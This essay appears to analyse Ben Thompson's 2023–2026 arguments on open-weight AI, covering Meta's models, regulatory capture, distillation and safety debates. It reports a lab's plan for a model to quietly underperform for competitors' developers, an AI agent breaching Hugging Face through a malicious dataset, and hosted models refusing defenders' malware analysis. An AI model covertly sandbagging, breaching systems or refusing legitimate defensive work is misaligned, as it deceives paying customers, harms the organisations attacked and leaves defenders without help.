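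Siegler expected Meta to say it had never abandoned openness, but he thought it plainly had. He doubted that Zuckerberg would have said much about open models if Meta had been in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had still been far ahead of everyone. Some of Meta's critics accepted the argument for open models anyway. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open-source AI.

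Meta released the larger model on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model rivalled the leading Chinese open models and sometimes beat them. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called it easily the strongest open model from an American company, but placed it behind the three-month-old Kimi K3. He thought it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

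A few days earlier, Meta had launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Meta still was not following Thompson's April advice, which depended on giving away a model good enough to take business from the frontier labs.

Meta and Apple worked together to get Muse Spark Open running on Apple's desktop computers, according to Hardy (2026) in *Meta and Apple team up to bring powerful open-weight AI to Macs*. The model fits on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Thompson had long expected Apple to gain from free models, but Stratechery's summary of his October 20 Update described the partnership as coming "to everyone's surprise".

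Thompson wasn't convinced that running models locally would save anyone money. In a passage quoted by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), he imagined a future with plenty of computing power and very cheap, good-enough models in the cloud, and still found it hard to see "local inference penciling out economically". His July article suggests one reason, which is that a cloud company can keep its processors busy by combining requests from thousands of customers, while a computer on someone's desk is idle for much of the day.

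Thompson thought the real case for running a model at home might instead be that it is "free as in speech". Free-software programmers use this phrase to mean that people can use and change a program as they like, whereas "free as in beer" means only that it costs nothing.

Meta's licence limits this freedom, however. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta promised free use to "many developers", not all. Lambert found that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model, and that everyone must accept a policy on permitted uses. Llama's 700-million-user rule had affected far fewer companies.

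## Can open models check regulatory capture and the power of the closed labs?

Thompson's other argument is that the leading labs' warnings about AI also help their business, and that a government acting on them may protect those labs from competitors. This is usually called regulatory capture, where established firms shape rules to suit themselves. He made the argument in November 2023 in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, when open models were only a small part of it.

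### Who signed the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Thompson that autumn that it was hard to overstate the statement's effect on Washington. Thompson looked at where its signatories worked.

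| Company | Signatories | Thompson's view of its position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | In the lead, with real revenue from ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | 15 | Second, with deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google | 81 | Great products, but slow to release them |
| Microsoft | 7 | Making money from AI, but not in control of its models |
| Meta | 2, both junior | Had its own models and was gradually opening them |
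| Apple | 0 | Waiting for the market to come to it |
| Amazon | 0 | Waiting for the market to come to it |

Thompson concluded that the early winners "seem the most invested in generating alarm", and added that they weren't alarmed enough to stop work. He called this an "ultra-cynical analysis".

The numbers don't fit Thompson's argument very well. Google supplied 81 of the 135 signatures, or 60%, though Thompson thought it was struggling to ship products. Microsoft, which was already earning meaningful money from AI, supplied seven. Thompson explained each company separately (caution suited Google because AI threatened its business model), but separate explanations could have fitted almost any count. He also didn't adjust for how many AI researchers each company employed. Anthropic was then a small start-up, so its 15 signatures may be more telling than Google's 81.

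Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, replied that the signatories had held these fears for years. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Many of the other signatories were academics with no product to protect. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the labs made up their fears to hurt competitors, but it doesn't resolve Thompson's worry about the rules, because a sincere person can still ask for a rule that happens to protect their company.

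Meta was the "biggest surprise" to Thompson, because it had its own models, yet nobody prominent there had signed. He explained that Meta was betting on outsiders to build things that its apps could profit from. In 2023 he used openness to explain why Meta was quiet. He wanted the government to wait, and he didn't yet propose open models as a remedy for the other companies' power.

### What Biden's order required

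President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before Thompson's article. Thompson thought the order treated AI as dangerous from the start and barely considered the benefits. Many of the harms it listed, such as learning to build a bomb, were already easy with the internet. He compared the administration to Bill Gates, who missed the smartphone because he pictured the phone as an accessory to the PC. He argued that regulation works best after an invention, when people can see what needs correcting. He attributed the order partly to "some of the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture" in the industry's history.

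Thompson wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits on model size if they were "registered and approved", which would suit large firms. But the order didn't cap model size or require approval. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government, share its safety test results and describe how it protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

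The general threshold was high enough that Meta could have trained and published its largest Llama 3.1 model without triggering the reporting rule. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and Meta trained 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. But a later administration could have lowered the threshold or turned reporting into licensing, and Thompson's objection makes more sense as a warning about that.

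The order also required the Commerce Department to study open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reported in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

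When Washington did intervene forcefully, in June 2026, it ordered Anthropic, one of the labs that had asked for regulation, to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Any attempt by Anthropic to capture its regulators had therefore failed.

### Anthropic's belief in itself

Thompson discussed that episode on June 15 in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He thought Anthropic sincerely believed its own safety arguments and so felt free to do things that were also good for business. His argument therefore no longer depended on the labs being cynical.

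His main example was a safeguard in Fable. Anthropic had announced that the model would quietly become less helpful to people developing frontier language models. It said it didn't want to speed up other developers whose systems posed similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon backed down and said Fable would openly pass the affected requests to an older model. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models.

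Thompson didn't object to Anthropic refusing to help competitors, but he took the secret version of that refusal as proof that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be making frontier models. He wrote that he respects the company's unity of belief and business, "and I fear it", because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal.

Anthropic's wording supports a narrower reading, that the company worries about developers with weaker safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement Anthropic published in July. He asked for the same mandatory tests for open and closed models. Still, secretly weakening a product customers pay for is serious, and Thompson was right that it showed the company could alter its models to enforce its own policies.

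In his July article on Chinese models, Thompson argued that open weights strike "a fatal blow" to the idea that only Anthropic can be entrusted with AI. A model like Kimi K3 does show that Anthropic can't keep the technology to itself, but it doesn't resolve Anthropic's worry that some people who download it will use it unsafely.

### A second supplier for software companies

Open models may do more to limit the labs' commercial power. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need to own the product people work in, because otherwise they are selling software companies a component that someone else can copy. Owning it puts them in competition with their own customers. In an essay Thompson quoted, Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned against a world that cedes its value to "a few models that eat everything they see".

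A good open model gives software companies an alternative to the closed labs. Nadella told Thompson that Microsoft's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including open-weight ones. Thompson had argued in the spring that agents work best when one company makes both the model and the harness. In September, after building a harness himself, he admitted in *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) that he had "wavered" on how much this matters.

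Whoever runs a model also gets data on how people use it, which can help train the next one. Thompson thinks this is a major reason the labs sell subscriptions so cheaply. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude tokens or $14,000 worth of tokens for Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A company that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its usage data but gives up a discount of 97% or more.

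By August, open models were good enough to be a real alternative to closed ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Yet businesses were still paying Anthropic's premium prices in late July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Thompson also noticed that people tend to stay with the harness they started with. Interconnects has forecast that the frontier labs will remain an oligopoly, much like today's cloud companies, while open models create more total value but spread it over many firms. If so, open models would limit what the labs can charge without ending their lead.

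The companies that want this outcome have their own motives. On July 24, after Kimi K3 came out, Microsoft organised a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon rents out the computers, and Microsoft wants more suppliers. Thompson's 2023 test would make a reader suspicious of them too. But Google and OpenAI also signed, which doesn't fit a simple account of closed labs trying to suppress open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

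### Should American labs have to allow distillation?

Thompson's most specific proposal concerns distillation, which Chinese labs use to train their models on the outputs of American frontier models. Distillation has become more valuable as labs rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Building those tasks from scratch is expensive, and learning from a stronger model saves much of the work. Thompson thought distillation was a big advantage for Chinese labs, though not the whole explanation for China's success.

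The frontier labs' terms of service forbid American developers of open models from learning from the labs' models, and the developers are supposed to comply. Some of them learn from Chinese models instead. Thompson gave the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used Chinese models to start its own reinforcement learning. If those Chinese models had learned from Claude or ChatGPT, Thinking Machines was indirectly learning from Claude or ChatGPT too.

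Thompson proposed a law with two parts:

- Collecting data to train a model would count as fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some uses without permission.
- AI companies could no longer forbid distillation in their terms of service, at least for US companies.

Under Thompson's proposal, the labs would get protection from copyright lawsuits, and in return they would have to let others learn from their models as the labs had learned from the internet. Thompson asked who is wronged by distillation, given how the labs got their own data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a similar point about an industry that has faced lawsuits over allegedly pirated books. But writers and publishers would lose their claims against the labs, and Thompson didn't suggest giving them anything in exchange.

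The more common objection is that nobody will pay for frontier research if competitors can copy the results at once. Dean Ball wrote that labs recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before others catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until a rival matches it. With a six-month lead, the lab makes $1 billion. If distillation cuts the lead to three months, it loses $500 million.

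In June Thompson called it "legitimate" to worry that labs might never cover their costs because free models copy them so fast. In July he answered that sales will grow enough to make up for lower prices. In the example, the lab would have to double its monthly earnings to $1 billion to make up for losing half its lead. That could well happen while demand for AI agents is growing so quickly, but it is a forecast, and a law would remain in force even if the forecast turned out wrong. His better answer, for the short term, is that Chinese labs already distil American models, so letting American companies do it too may not shorten the lead by much.

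Anthropic opposes distillation for a different reason. Amodei argues that distilling a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so it lets China get around American limits on chip exports. He wants the government to crack down on "industrial-scale" operations, particularly those that an authoritarian state supports. A law that covered only US companies would still allow that crackdown. But if an American company distilled Claude and published the weights, Chinese labs could download them.

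The law might also achieve less than Thompson hopes. It would change what labs can write in their contracts, but Anthropic already has technical safeguards against distillation in Fable. Unless the law covered those too, a lab could drop the ban from its terms and keep using its safeguards to block distillation. The July letter didn't go as far as Thompson. Its signatories defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

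### The Hugging Face breach

Thompson thought cybersecurity was the one good reason to be afraid of Chinese models. His example was an attack that July on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset and spread through the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

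The security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying malware from an attacker writing it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

Thompson called this situation "insane". He blamed the Trump administration's directives for keeping defenders from using Fable or OpenAI's Sol for security work, and said American companies now depended on China for their defence. He argued that dangerous models were already widely available, so the only workable defence was to give defenders the best models too. He wanted the government to loosen the restrictions on Fable and Sol and to put American open models on an equal footing with China's.

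The day after his article, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. They included Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This weakens the assumption that a model is safe as long as its developer keeps the weights private. It also means the incident is not evidence of how attackers use open models.

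The safeguards got in the defenders' way. A lab can remove that obstacle for people it has vetted without publishing anything, and Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme for doing so, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also states, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which complicates Thompson's argument. But the company did recommend having a capable model ready on one's own machines, partly to keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house, which vetted access to a model on someone else's servers doesn't do.

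Thompson's claim about defenders also became harder to make as a general claim. The summary of his later article "Autonomy and Innovation", on Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page, begins "Incentives favor offense when it comes to agentic cybersecurity". If attackers have the advantage, defenders need good tools even more, but each stronger model that anyone can download also helps attackers, perhaps before it helps defenders.

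### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open weights is that a mistake is permanent, because the developer can't recall the model or keep its safeguards in place. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists both problems and adds that misuse is harder to trace. It also says that open models benefit research and people with fewer resources. Even the companies behind the July letter conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

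Supporters of open models argued that openness makes AI safer overall, because more people can find faults and build protections. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. Defenders can patch software in days, so the cybersecurity rule of thumb that openness improves safety may not carry over to biology.

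Thompson didn't discuss biological weapons in his July article. The closest he has come to a reply is a 2023 remark, made about much weaker models, that people could already find dangerous information online. The argument that dangerous models are already available is a good reason not to restrict a model that adds little to what attackers have, but it can't justify releasing one that adds a lot.

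Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and exempting weaker models made by start-ups and universities. He denies ever wanting a ban on open weights, and he thinks testing should settle whether open models are riskier. The same tests could still be harder for open models to pass, because they have to be safe even after strangers alter them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face breach, raises a similar problem. It would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems, and no developer can throttle a copy on someone else's computer. A rule prompted by a closed lab's accident could therefore restrict open models, much as Thompson fears.

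In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the strongest models. By then 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to help make such pacing possible. Thompson accepted that the concern was sincere, but pointed out that a slowdown would also give the labs time to solve business problems that rapid progress had created.

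His deeper objection was to the government control it would take. In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted, he said he would "rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out" than accept national or global regulation of intelligence. He added, "Surviving isn't everything". He was judging how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of freedom, and someone who thinks the danger is large has little reason to agree with him.

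A critic can also distrust the labs as much as Thompson does and still want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Thompson had said much the same of the signatories in 2023. But Karpf concluded that the industry can't restrain itself and outside monitors will have little effect unless the government can punish the companies they monitor, as it can punish banks.
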